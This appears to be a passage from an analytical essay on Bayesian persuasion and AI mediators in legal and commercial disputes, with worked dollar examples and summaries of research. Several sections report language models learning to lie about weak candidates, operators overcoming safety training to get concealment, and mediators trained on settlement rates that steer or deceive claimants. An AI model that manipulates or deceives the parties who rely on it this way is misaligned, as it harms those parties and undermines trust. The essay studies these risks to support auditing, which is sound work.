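So the prosecutor cannot make the judge think worse of defendants on average. The prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit, and will convict at a 50% belief in guilt just as surely as at 100%. Any certainty above 50% is of no use to the prosecutor, who can bring it down to 50% by grouping innocent defendants with guilty ones. Under the prosecutor's best rule, the judge acquits only when certain of innocence and is exactly undecided when convicting, because if the judge were any surer of guilt, the prosecutor could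 add more innocent defendants to the group.

### The $100,000 dispute with a capped offer

This example is the same as the earlier $100,000 dispute, except that the respondent's insurer caps the offer at $50,000, and the offer stands whatever the mediator says. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that a strong claim always wins at trial and a weak one always loses. Out of every 1,000 claims like this one, 800 are strong and 200 are weak. Only the mediator can tell which kind this one is.

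A trial costs each side $10,000, as before. If the claimant thinks there is a probability *p* that the claim is strong, a trial is worth

*p* × $100,000 − $10,000

to them. That is no more than the $50,000 on offer when *p* is 60% or less. At the prior of 80% a trial is worth $70,000, so a claimant who hears nothing refuses the offer.

The respondent would like a rule that brings the claimant down to 60% as often as possible. Suppose the mediator recommends settlement in every weak case and in a share *q* of the strong ones. A claimant who knows this and hears "settle" puts the chance of a strong claim at

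0.8*q* ÷ (0.8*q* + 0.2).

Setting this equal to 60% gives *q* = 37.5%. In 1,000 disputes, the mediator recommends settlement to all 200 claimants with weak claims and 300 of the 800 with strong ones, so 60% of the 500 who receive the recommendation have strong claims. The other 500 learn that their claims are strong and go to trial. Half the claimants end up believing there is a 60% chance that their claim is strong, and half are certain of it, so the average belief is still the 80% they started with.

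A claimant at exactly 60% doesn't mind whether they settle, and the calculation assumes they do. In practice the mediator would stop a little short of 37.5%.

| What the mediator does | Settlement rate | Claimant's expected receipt | Respondent's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about the claim's strength | 0% | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Always reveals whether the claim is strong | 20% | $82,000 | $98,000 |
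| Follows the respondent's best rule | 50% | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Always recommends settlement, to a claimant who trusts it | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

In the second row, full disclosure costs the respondent $8,000 more than silence, so this respondent would not want an honest forecaster. Claimants with worthless claims now take the $50,000, when beating them at trial would have cost the respondent only $10,000. This assumes the offer stands, since a respondent who could hear the same forecast and withdraw the offer would do so in every weak case.

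Under the best rule, the respondent deliberately overpays the weak claimants. It loses $40,000 on each weak claimant by settling, and saves $60,000 on each strong claimant who settles instead of collecting $100,000 at trial. The 60% limit allows three strong claimants to settle for every two weak ones, so each group of five saves the respondent $180,000 and costs it $80,000, a net gain of $100,000. The 200 weak claims make 100 such groups, so the respondent gains $10 million over 1,000 disputes, or $10,000 per dispute, which is the difference between $90,000 and $80,000.

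Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method gives the same answer using a graph of the respondent's expected cost against the claimant's belief. The cost is $50,000 for beliefs up to 60%, then jumps to $70,000 and rises steadily to $110,000 at 100%. If a rule splits claimants between two beliefs, the respondent's expected cost lies on the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The line from 60% to 100% passes through $80,000 at the prior of 80%, and no other split gives a lower cost.

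Claimants receive $70,000 on average, the same as they would have with no mediator. The 300 claimants with strong cases each take $40,000 less than a trial would have paid them, and the 200 with weak cases each end up $60,000 better off. These amounts cancel, so claimants as a group gain nothing from the mediator's knowledge, and all the money saved on trials goes to the respondent.

The last row of the table assumes instead that the claimant doesn't know the rule. This claimant takes every recommendation as a sincere report that the claim is weak, so the mediator can make the recommendation every time. An even more ruthless mediator would tell claimants with weak claims to fight, which would reduce the respondent's cost to $42,000.

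### Why the cap matters

Without the cap, the respondent could offer $70,000. A claimant who knows nothing beyond the 80% would accept, every case would settle, and the respondent would pay $10,000 less than under the best rule with the cap. The respondent needs persuasion only because the insurer won't pay enough to settle without it.

With a higher cap on the offer, the mediator has less persuading to do. At $60,000, the claimant settles at any belief up to 70%, the best rule settles two-thirds of cases, and the respondent's cost falls to $76,667. The claimant still averages $70,000. Once the offer reaches $70,000, a mediator that serves the respondent does best to say nothing about the claim's strength, because anything it reveals could only lead some claimants to refuse. An auditor should therefore count withholding a forecast as part of the mediator's signal rule.

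The mediator's knowledge matters as well as the cap, because a mediator that forecasts trials better has more room to steer. Suppose its forecasts are less sharp, so that claims it rates strong win 90% of the time and claims it rates weak win 40%. The average is still 80%, but the weak claims are now less weak, so the mediator can settle fewer strong claims along with them. With the $50,000 cap, the best rule settles a third of cases and saves the respondent $6,667 on average.

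### Why settlement rates can reward steering

Of the four mediators in the table, the one that deceives everyone has the highest settlement rate, and the respondent's best rule has the second highest. Full disclosure, which gives claimants the most, ranks third.

This can happen even if nobody instructs the mediator to favour the respondent. Suppose a company trains a mediator only to settle as many cases as possible, and the claimants know the mediator's rule and update their beliefs correctly. The mediator can settle at most 500 of 1,000 disputes, by recommending settlement to all the weak claimants and 300 of the strong ones. This is also the best rule for the respondent. If the claimants are trusting, the same training produces the outcome in the last row of the table.

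Every trial costs the two parties $20,000 between them, so a low settlement rate isn't good either. But the settlement rate in this dispute doesn't show whether a mediator is saving people the cost of a trial or talking them out of good claims. A better measure would compare what settling claimants received with the mediator's own forecast of what their claims were worth. It would immediately expose the respondent's best rule, because under that rule 300 of the 500 settlements paid $50,000 for a claim worth $90,000 after costs.

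### When the claimant knows who is paying

Suppose the claimant learns that the respondent pays for the mediator, but nothing else about how it works. A mediator that serves the respondent and has made no binding commitment would try to get strong claimants to settle and weak ones to go to trial and lose. Advice to settle would then be a sign that the claim is strong. A claimant who realized this would refuse to settle, so the mediator would gain nothing by giving the advice, and its recommendations would carry no information. No cases would settle, which gives the first row of the table: $70,000 for the claimant and a $90,000 cost for the respondent.

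When the mediator follows the respondent's best rule, a claimant who ignores the mediator loses nothing on average, while the respondent loses its $10,000 saving. But a claimant who ignores an honest mediator gives up $12,000, so suspicion about the payer can hurt claimants too.

A claimant in a position to walk away can also ask for a better rule. If the mediator recommended settlement to 25% of strong claimants instead of 37.5%, the claimant would receive $74,000 on average and the respondent would pay $86,000. Both would do better than if the claimant ignored the mediator. The respondent would not accept a rate below about 17%, where its saving disappears, and would never accept full disclosure on these terms.

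Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, observed similar bargaining between language models. When the same two models interacted repeatedly and the receiver remembered earlier rounds, the sender tended to be honest at first, then lied more because lying benefited it, and settled at a fairly low rate of lying after the receiver retaliated. They suggest that a sender's commitment holds only if the receiver accepts it, because the receiver can make both sides worse off by ignoring the signals. An insurer or a claimants' law firm that appears before the same mediator every week could bargain this way, but a person with one claim could not.

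Disclosing the rule would fix only part of the problem. If the claimant fully understands the 37.5%, the word "settle" no longer implies that the claim is weak, so the mediator has implied nothing false. But a claimant asked beforehand would have little reason to agree to a mediator that is worth nothing to them and $10,000 to the other side. So the respondent's best rule would probably still fail the working test's question about prior agreement.

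### Can a mediator commit to a rule?

The calculation assumes that the mediator sticks to its rule. After seeing a strong claim, it must sometimes tell the claimant to go to trial, even though the respondent would be better off if it didn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow give realistic examples of such commitment, including a school's grading policy, a rating agency's scoring procedure, and drug trials whose designs must be registered in advance. They also show that a sender with less power to commit cannot gain more than one with full power. So $10,000 is the most a respondent in this dispute can gain by persuading a claimant who knows the rule and reasons correctly. If an auditor found respondents saving more than that on the same mix of claims, the claimants must have misunderstood the rule or reasoned incorrectly.

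Software can commit to rules that no human mediator could follow reliably, such as misleading exactly 37.5% of strong claimants, because it can draw random numbers. But the claimant can't check which rule it follows, and the operator can change the instructions overnight. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a language model's advice as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify.

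In one experiment, eight models each received a number between 0 and 1 and were told that a listener would try to guess it. A model's payoff was highest if the guess was too high by a set amount, its bias. In the standard theory, a sender in this position should name only a range, and the ranges should become fewer and wider as the bias grows, from seven at the smallest bias tested to two at the largest. The models instead announced the true number plus their bias, and stressing honesty or payoff in the prompt made almost no difference. On a scale where 1 means that the message reveals everything, their messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96, against 0.18 to 0.53 for the sender in the theory.

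The result offers limited reassurance because the simulated listener had learned each model's habits and could subtract the exaggeration, so vagueness would not have helped the models. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say the study cannot show what the models would do where vagueness did help. When told how many ranges the theory called for, four reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they could work out such ranges. A constant exaggeration also harms anyone who believes the stated number. If a mediator lowers an 80% forecast to 68%, an insurer that has seen hundreds of its forecasts can add the 12 points back, but a claimant with a single dispute has no earlier forecasts from which to learn the correction.

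### Can the claimant know the rule?

In most mediations nobody announces the signal rule, so the parties would have to infer it. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who sees a message, acts, learns the truth and gradually works out the rule. It finds that the sender does markedly worse with the rule that is best against a receiver who already knows it than with one designed to be easy to learn. That gives a payer some reason to make its rule plain, but only if it will meet the same people again. A claimant who settles never finds out what a trial would have brought, so they would learn little about the rule even from a second dispute.

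A mediator could also just state its rule. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a persuader describes its own honesty during the conversation. A seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80% chance that the seller is lying. The listener can then discount the praise by the right amount. But the persuader chooses those percentages to win acceptance, and nothing forces it to follow them.

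In 1,000 scenarios, one language model tried to persuade another. Both knew about Bayesian persuasion, and the persuader had all the probabilities and payoffs. Messages that set out the calculation succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 38% for messages built on ordinary rhetoric and 21% for simple ones.

He and colleagues then checked whether the listeners were following the arithmetic. Using 100 scenarios, they compared correct calculations with wrong ones, and with calculations that looked right but had no bearing on the decision. Among listeners who knew the theory, the success rates were 80% for correct calculations, 56% for wrong ones and 75% for irrelevant ones. Among those who didn't, they were 55%, 26% and 47%. The listeners noticed wrong answers, but irrelevant calculations worked nearly as well as relevant ones. Some of the 25 AI researchers who compared the messages also said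 that the calculations lent "a sense of authority", even when they hadn't fully checked them.

The study has clear limits, since nobody was giving up real money and small models tend to accept almost anything. Still, a mediator that shows its calculations may gain trust that the calculations don't justify. A published rule is of little use to a claimant unless someone independent has confirmed that the system follows it.

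### What if the claimant updates badly?

People don't apply Bayes's theorem exactly, and the direction of their error matters a lot. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives several mathematical models of how people update their beliefs. Two of these models are easy to apply to the capped dispute.

Some people move only part of the way from their prior to the correct posterior. If a claimant moves half as far as they should, the mediator's recommendation has to justify a belief of 40% before the claimant's own belief falls to 60%. The mediator can then recommend settlement to only one strong claimant in six, and the respondent saves nothing. Other people give too little weight to the base rate, meaning how often such claims succeed in general. A base rate of 80% is odds of four to one. In the model that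 Cheng and colleagues use, a claimant who gives the base rate half weight treats those odds as two to one (the square root of four), and the mediator can tell three-quarters of strong claimants to settle.

| How the claimant updates | Settlement rate under the respondent's best rule | Claimant's expected receipt | Respondent's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves half as far as they should | 33% | $76,667 | $90,000 |
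| Correctly | 50% | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Gives the base rate half weight | 80% | $58,000 | $62,000 |

Being stubborn therefore protects the claimant, but forgetting the base rate costs them $12,000. Claimants who have never seen another case are probably the most likely to forget it.

A mediator that could tell these people apart would apply a different rule to each. Cheng and colleagues give some evidence that systems can learn to handle listeners who update their beliefs differently. They turned criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, from 1674 to 1913, into persuasion games in which a prosecutor model reveals evidence to a court model. Large models could imitate the different ways of updating when prompted with the equations. Small models trained to persuade a mixture of these listeners shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on listeners that updated correctly. The improvement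 is modest, and the listeners were again models.

A mediator's wording can influence a settlement before the mediator says anything about the case. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to include framing, which is a message that changes the receiver's prior without giving any news about the facts. Its running example is an advertiser that picks both a slogan for a clothing line and a pattern of discounts. A mediator might similarly open with a gloomy remark about how unpredictable trials are. Suppose the remark lowers the claimant's initial belief that the claim is strong from 80% to 70%, while 80% of claims are still strong. Under the best rule, the mediator can then tell 64% of strong claimants to settle, and the claimant's average falls from $70,000 to about $61,400.

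Dütting and colleagues also show that wording is hard to optimise when the signal rule is fixed, because a tiny error in predicting the receiver's belief can change their decision. Such errors matter less when the wording and the rule are chosen together. An AI mediator that runs the whole conversation controls both, so a review of its recommendations that leaves out its opening messages could miss a large part of its effect.

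The claimant may also have other sources of information. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies receivers who see outside evidence that the sender can neither see nor control, as a claimant with a lawyer would. The respondent's best rule is fragile against such claimants because it leaves them exactly undecided between settlement and trial, so slight encouragement from a lawyer is enough to send them to trial. A cautious mediator would have to leave a margin and settle fewer strong claims. It might learn how large a margin to leave, since the sender in that study meets its receiver many times and can observe how the receiver acts. Even imperfect independent advice is still one of the better protections a claimant can have.

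### How well language models persuade

The theory says what an ideal persuader could achieve. Several studies have tested whether language models come close.

Li and colleagues took three textbook problems and had models play them in ordinary language. In one, a professor writes references for students, a third of whom are strong, and an employer hires anyone who is at least as likely to be strong as weak. The professor wants every student hired. The professor's best strategy is to praise all the strong students and half the weak ones, which doubles the number hired compared with honest references. Li and colleagues used a search procedure that repeatedly proposed new prompts for each side and kept those that did well against the other. After about ten rounds, the two models were close to the theoretical solution. The model playing the professor always described strong students accurately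 and lied about some of the weak ones.

The models needed this search to reach that result. Li and colleagues report that models with ordinary safety training struggled to hide or blur information, so the researchers added a step that scored each message for how much it concealed. When they later removed the step, the outcome changed little. Safety training hindered the models, but an operator who optimised for results could overcome it.

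*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested how far seven models could each move a small Llama model towards a claim on a contested topic. The study used 475 test cases and a scale from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support). With one message, the best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, gained an average of 0.23 points. With three rounds, it gained 1.27, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.04 and GPT-4o at 0.62. Larger models also varied their messages more as the conversation went on, which suggests that they were adapting to the replies. Mediation usually takes many rounds, so the single-message figures are a poor guide to what a mediator could do.

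Much of the measured effect depended on the listener. The same DeepSeek-R1 moved a Mistral model by 1.48 points with a single message, over six times as far as it moved the Llama. These gains are also hard to interpret as Bayesian persuasion, because listeners who start with accurate beliefs and update correctly cannot, on average, move towards the persuader's position. Steady gains of more than a point suggest that the listeners either started with wrong beliefs or were credulous. Cheng and You had 45 people check some of the transcripts, and they thought the listeners' changes of mind looked reasonable, but that can't show which explanation is right.

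All the models tested in that study are old by late 2026, and newer ones are probably more persuasive. Adding the skill also takes few resources, so a payer wouldn't need a leading laboratory's help to build a persuasive mediator. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to raise a three-billion-parameter model's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points. He et al. trained an even smaller model on about 1,700 successful conversations from a larger one. Its success rate with explicit calculations rose from 51% to 95%, close to the larger model's 98%.

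*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest models and tests how disclosure changes the behaviour of those who receive it. Ten models bargained over a single item, each playing both buyer and seller. In one version the two sides learned only whether a profitable deal existed, and in another they learned each other's exact limits. Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from 0 for no agreement to 1 for an equal split of the gain. When the sides knew each other's exact limits and could exchange up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

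The same disclosure therefore helped one model reach balanced deals and made another much worse at it. Some platforms now let software negotiate for the parties. A mediator's signal rule that is harmless with one company's agents can produce lopsided deals with another's, so a buyer should ask which agents the maker used to test the mediator.

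## When a mediator should withhold information

Making the mediator tell both parties everything it knows would work only briefly, though it is the simplest remedy for steering. In the $100,000 dispute, a respondent who learned that the claimant would take $70,000 would offer little more than that. Claimants would anticipate this and stop telling the mediator their limits, so the mediator would soon have nothing worth disclosing.

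Confidentiality encourages people to talk, but it also sometimes lets a mediator prevent a trial by leaving a party in doubt about a fact that the party wants to know.

### Hiding a weak opponent

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models countries on the brink of war, but its arithmetic also fits a lawsuit. Suppose two business partners are dividing $100,000 from a failed venture, and a trial would cost $30,000 of it. Each partner's evidence is either strong or weak, with even odds, and only that partner knows which. If their evidence is equally good, a trial gives them $35,000 each. If one has strong evidence and the other weak, the strong partner gets the whole $70,000.

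A strong partner who knows nothing about the other expects $52,500 from a trial, halfway between $70,000 and $35,000, and so turns down an equal split that would give each partner $50,000. A weak partner expects only $17,500 from a trial and would gladly accept the split.

A mediator can do better by asking each partner in private how good their evidence is, and then following a rule that both of them know:

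| What the partners report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes $70,000 for the strong partner and $30,000 for the weak one in five cases out of eight, and an equal split in the other three |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split half the time, and ends the mediation the other half |

No other rule leads to fewer trials with these numbers, according to the formulas of Hörner and colleagues. If everyone is honest and accepts the proposals, half of the disputes between two strong partners go to trial and all other disputes settle. Disputes between two strong partners are a quarter of the total, so 87.5% of all disputes settle.

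**Why a strong partner accepts.** Take 16 strong partners. Eight of them face a weak opponent, and three of those eight hear a proposal for an equal split. The other eight face a strong opponent, and four of them hear the same proposal. So a strong partner who hears it knows there is a three-in-seven chance that the opponent is weak, which makes a trial worth

3/7 × $70,000 + 4/7 × $35,000 = $50,000.

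The mediator is proposing exactly that, so the strong partner has no reason to refuse. If the mediator had revealed that the opponent was weak, the partner would have held out for $70,000.

A weak partner tells the truth because claiming to be strong gains nothing. An honest weak partner gets $50,000 against a weak opponent and an average of $37,500 against a strong one, or $43,750 overall. A bluffer gets an average of $62,500 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, the bluffer gets $50,000 half the time, and the other half the mediator quits and the bluffer gets nothing at trial. The bluffer's overall average is also $43,750.

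Strong partners don't gain by posing as weak either. If they did so, their best plan would be to reject whatever the mediator proposed and go to trial, which brings them $52,500, the same as they get by being honest.

Hiding an opponent's weakness from a strong partner prevents trials. If the mediator never did this, it would have to propose $70,000 for the strong partner in every mixed dispute, because a strong partner who knew the opponent was weak would accept nothing less. A successful bluff would then pay $70,000 instead of $62,500, so the mediator would need a harsher deterrent. It would have to quit in four out of five disputes where both partners claimed to be strong, and only 80% of disputes would settle.

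| | Disputes settled | Weak partner's average | Strong partner's average | Average before knowing which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dispute goes to trial | 0% | $17,500 | $52,500 | $35,000 |
| Mediator never hides a weak opponent | 80% | $40,000 | $54,000 | $47,000 |
| Mediator sometimes hides one | 87.5% | $43,750 | $52,500 | $48,125 |

Concealment costs strong partners $1,500 compared with openness, though they still do as well as they would at trial. Weak partners gain $3,750.

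An arbitrator could order $62,500 for the strong partner in every mixed dispute, but if a mediator proposed that amount, the strong partner would refuse and take $70,000 at trial. Instead, the mediator sometimes proposes $70,000 and sometimes $50,000. Strong partners accept either proposal and get the same $62,500 on average. Hörner and colleagues prove that in their model, a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents as many conflicts as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision.

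### When concealment stops working

Concealment helps in this example only if between 40% and about 57% of partners are strong. Below 40%, a strong partner who hears a proposal for an equal split will suspect that the opponent is weak and refuse. Direct talks can then, in theory, do as well as a mediator. Above about 57%, strong partners accept an equal split without any information.

The type of secret also matters. The quality of one partner's evidence affects what both would get at trial, while a person's dread of the courtroom affects only that person. Hörner and colleagues note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage for a mediator over direct talks when the private information was about the cost of fighting. Most lawsuits involve both types of secret.

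The hardest condition to meet is that the mediator must really quit. When both partners are strong, it must walk away half the time, even though both would prefer $50,000 to the $35,000 they would get at trial. If it never walked away, a weak partner could average $56,250 by claiming to be strong, and the mediator could no longer trust what the partners told it. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

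A company that trains its mediator to settle as many cases as possible will find this commitment hard to keep. Adri's process would also make the threat less convincing, because it allows up to 15 proposals in a week, so a party that bluffs and loses one proposal can wait for the next.

Hörner and colleagues assume an unbiased mediator that starts with no information of its own, wants only to prevent conflict, and follows a rule that both sides know. A mediator secretly paid by one partner breaks most of these assumptions. It could tell that partner whenever the other was weak, and that partner would demand $70,000 each time.

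### Adding noise on purpose

In many disputes only one side has the important information. Suppose a contractor knows what some extra work cost, which could be anywhere from nothing to $100,000. The customer decides how much to pay and wants to pay exactly the cost, while the contractor wants to be paid a fixed amount above it. If the customer believed whatever figure the contractor gave, the contractor would exaggerate.

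This is the standard model of strategic communication, and *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) works out the best a mediator can do in it. The mediator hears the contractor's figure in private and recommends a payment, which the customer is free to ignore. The best mediator makes the contractor's information less precise and adds random noise. Under one optimal rule, the mediator sometimes recommends a fixed low payment, whatever the contractor reported. Otherwise, its recommendation depends only on which band the reported figure falls in.

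Random noise is essential here because it keeps the customer from working back from a recommendation to the exact cost, so the contractor has less to fear from telling the truth. A mediator that only relayed or blurred the contractor's figure would add nothing, since the contractor could be just as vague without a mediator.

How much this helps depends on how far apart the two sides are:

- If the contractor wants up to $12,500 more than the cost, the two can do as well by talking directly, as long as they go back and forth.
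- Between $12,500 and $50,000, the best mediator does better than any fixed number of rounds of direct talk.
- Above $50,000, neither direct talk nor a mediator helps, and the customer might as well guess.

If a contractor wants $30,000 too much, the customer learns nothing from a single direct message. The best mediator reduces the customer's expected squared error by 16%, a useful but modest gain, according to a formula restated in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026). Both sides benefit, because in this model any mediation rule that is better for the customer on average is also better for the contractor.

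A mediator's value also depends on how many choices the uninformed party has. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows that when one side has all the information and the other has only two possible actions, a mediator can't improve on long direct talks for either side. With three actions, it sometimes can. This weakens the case for filtering when a party only has to accept or reject a single offer. Mediators may be more useful among several informed parties. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) gives the example of competing firms that learn nothing from one another's public statements, because every firm would say the same thing, but can still share information through a mediator.

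### Mediators who take sides

The mediators in these models have no preference about the terms. In *Communication via a strategic mediator*, Ivanov (2010) studied a mediator that prefers a particular result and says whatever will bring it about. Ivanov found that for any disagreement between the expert and the decision-maker, some mediator of this kind serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one.

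Whether a mediator's bias helps depends on its direction. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, explain that Ivanov's useful mediator is biased in the opposite direction from the expert. In the contractor's case, the mediator would want the customer to pay less than the work cost. A mediator who chooses its words freely does no better than direct talk if it is unbiased or if it favors the contractor's side less strongly than the contractor does.

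Mechtenberg and Münster found an exception in which the mediator may be even more biased than the expert. Suppose damage comes in four equally likely grades, from 0 to 3, and the expert wants compensation 0.55 grades too high. The mediator is honest 80% of the time and otherwise pushes low reports up a step. An expert who sees grade 0 now has a reason not to report grade 1, because the mediator might turn it into a top report and produce a payment that even this expert thinks is too high. The customer's expected squared error is 0.27 with this mediator, down from 0.50 when the expert reports directly.

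The customer does best when they know about the 20% chance of distortion. A customer who hears the top report and allows for that chance pays for 2.36 grades, but one who thinks the mediator is always honest pays for 2.5. That mistake raises the expected squared error slightly, to 0.29, which is still well below the 0.50 of direct talk. In *Mediated Persuasion*, Kosenko (2020) also found that a mediator can help the receiver, though never the sender. The receiver's ideal mediator wants to reveal more than the sender does, but not everything.

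### When does bias matter?

Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, looked for the conditions under which a mediator's bias changes the result. One party knows which of two situations is the true one, and the other party must act. The mediator commits to a publicly known plan that gives one of them the best possible average result. Salamanca found three cases:

| Circumstances | Effect of the mediator's bias |
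|---|---|
| The informed party is likely to have a reason to lie | None, because no mediator can get useful information across |
| A reason to lie is unlikely, and the decision-maker would not react much more strongly to the truth than the informed party wants | None, because both biases lead to the same plan |
| A reason to lie is unlikely, but the decision-maker would react far more strongly | A mediator who favours the decision-maker passes on some information, and one who favours the informed party passes on none |

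One of Salamanca's numerical examples falls in the last case. It can be illustrated with a contractor who knows whether a building defect is minor or serious, and a client who decides how many inspections to order. The defect has a 10% chance of being serious. If it is minor, the contractor wants no inspections and the client wants one. If it is serious, the contractor wants two and the client wants 11. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number of inspections it wants and the number ordered.

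With no information, the client orders two inspections. A mediator that favours the client always recommends three inspections for a serious defect. For a minor defect, it recommends one inspection with probability 5/9 and three with probability 4/9. The client's average loss falls from 9 to 8, but the contractor's rises from 3.6 to 4.2, and the contractor is worse off whether the defect is minor or serious.

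The contractor can refuse this mediation but may be afraid to, because the client might take a refusal as a sign of a serious defect and order all 11 inspections. Salamanca suggests that the contractor could say openly that they would refuse in either situation, so the refusal reveals nothing, and a reasonable client should believe this. But a party facing a default mediator in a standard contract may not think of that argument or get a chance to make it.

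The example also shows that a mediator can give both sides equal weight and still choose a plan that favours one of them. The total loss is 12.2 with the client's preferred plan and 12.6 with no mediator, so a mediator that minimised the total would choose the client's plan.

None of this justifies hiding who pays the mediator. Salamanca's mediator has no stake in the outcome, and both parties know its plan. In Ivanov's work and in Mechtenberg and Münster's, the decision-makers know enough about the mediator's bias to allow for it. A party who believes a biased mediator is neutral can't allow for the bias.

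### When the mediator can check the facts

*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) comes closest to the case of a mediator that works for one party. Its mediator sides with an informed sender, commits to a rule that the receiver knows, and must rely on the sender's report of the facts. The paper compares this arrangement with direct talk and with Bayesian persuasion, in which the mediator's message depends on the facts themselves.

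In one example, a platform stands between a software seller and three buyers, two general users and one specialist. The software suits either general users or specialists, and there is a 20% chance that it suits specialists. Each buyer will buy if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the software suits them. The seller knows which kind it is and only wants to make as many sales as possible.

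If the seller talks to buyers directly, it can expect only the two general users to buy. If the platform can inspect the software, it can describe all specialist software and half of general software as "could suit either". Buyers who hear this think there is a one-in-three chance that the software is for specialists, so all three buy. Overall, the seller averages 2.6 sales.

A platform that relies on the seller's word can't use that rule, because sellers of general software would claim to have specialist software and make three sales every time. To remove this temptation, the platform must sometimes label specialist software as specialist, which leaves only one buyer. Under the best rule, it does this a third of the time and otherwise labels specialist software "could suit either". It also gives that label to a third of general software. Sellers of both kinds then average 2.33 sales and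 have no reason to lie.

| How information reaches the buyers | Seller's average sales |
|---|---|
| Direct talk | 2.00 |
| Platform relies on the seller's report | 2.33 |
| Platform inspects the software | 2.60 |

Corrao and Dai prove that this gap is general when the sender wants the same thing whatever the facts are. Whenever persuasion serves the sender better than direct talk, it also serves the sender better than a mediator that relies on the sender's word. In this example, the buyers benefit from the restriction too. Their combined gain is about 10% higher than when the platform can inspect the software and uses the rule that is best for the seller.

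This means a payer can gain more from an AI mediator with its own evidence than from one that relies only on what the parties say. The need to keep the payer's reports honest limits what a mediator can do for that payer, but the limit disappears if the mediator can read the claim file and forecast the trial itself. Buyers may value outside data because it guards against lying parties, but it also gives a partisan mediator more power.

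### What happened in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the model of Hörner and colleagues on 144 people, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College. The participants played in pairs for shares of 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they failed to agree. The computer secretly made each player strong or weak, and a strong player took all 70 in a conflict with a weak one. The game has the same structure as the partners' dispute, with points in place of thousands of dollars.

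Each participant played 20 rounds in which the two sides sent each other messages and then made demands, and 20 rounds with a computer mediator. The computer followed the theory's best rule, which stayed on a screen in the room throughout. In other rounds, a third participant acted as mediator without any announced rule. Players had an even chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half. With the lower chance, the best rule does not hide weak opponents.

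| | Even chance: direct | Even chance: computer | One-in-three chance: direct | One-in-three chance: computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 57% | 30% | 64% |
| Pairs that agreed | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |
| Agreement predicted with the best mediator | | 87.5% | | 78% |

The theory correctly predicted that weak players would be more honest with the computer. They were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to it as to their opponent, but this didn't produce more agreements. The human mediators did worse, with agreement rates of 50% and 40%.

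Part of the problem was that many weak players still lied, so both players often claimed to be strong, and the computer ended the mediation. In the sessions with an even chance, honest strong players also rejected more than a third of the equal splits the computer proposed.

Those rejections made sense. If everyone is honest, a strong player can expect 50 points from either fighting or accepting an equal split. If one weak player in ten bluffs, the opponent is slightly more likely to be weak, so fighting is worth 50.3 points and a strong player should refuse the split. If all strong players refuse, agreement falls from 87.5% to about 56%, even if everyone else is honest. Casella and colleagues prove that the best outcome collapses in this way whenever the best rule involves concealment and players expect any lying.

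Players also had little reason to learn better strategies, because most lost little by playing imperfectly, even though their mistakes together led to many failed agreements. When playing as strong in the sessions with an even chance, 93% of participants lost less than 5% by not choosing the best response to how others were playing. When playing as weak, 64% did.

Concealment can't be the whole explanation, because mediation also failed to increase agreement in the sessions where the computer hid nothing. In those sessions, many strong players lied or stayed silent, then rejected the proposal, which they could do without penalty. Casella and colleagues mention one other laboratory test of a theoretical mediation rule, by Blume, Lai and Lim. In that test, only one side had private information, and mediation increased honesty and moderately improved results.

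The participants were students playing for an average of $28, and experienced lawyers might follow the rule more closely. But anyone designing a mediator should allow for lies and mistakes. For the business partners, the rule that never hides a weak opponent is predicted to produce agreement only 80% of the time instead of 87.5%, but a little lying wouldn't make strong partners reject equal splits. Casella and colleagues didn't test that rule with an even chance, so its advantage is still theoretical.

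### Withholding that both parties would accept

Whether a party would accept a rule depends on whether it has seen the evidence yet. A business partner who hasn't would choose the rule that sometimes hides that an opponent is weak, because it is worth $48,125 on average, compared with $47,000 for the open rule. A partner who knows that their evidence is strong would prefer the open rule, which gives them $1,500 more. Goltsman and colleagues therefore judge rules "behind a veil of ignorance", before the informed party learns its information.

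This makes the working test's question about prior agreement more precise. A mediator may withhold information under a rule that both parties would have accepted before they knew how strong their cases were. Both must have heard the rule and its purpose in plain words. They must also have been able to refuse without the other side holding it against them, unlike the contractor in Salamanca's example.

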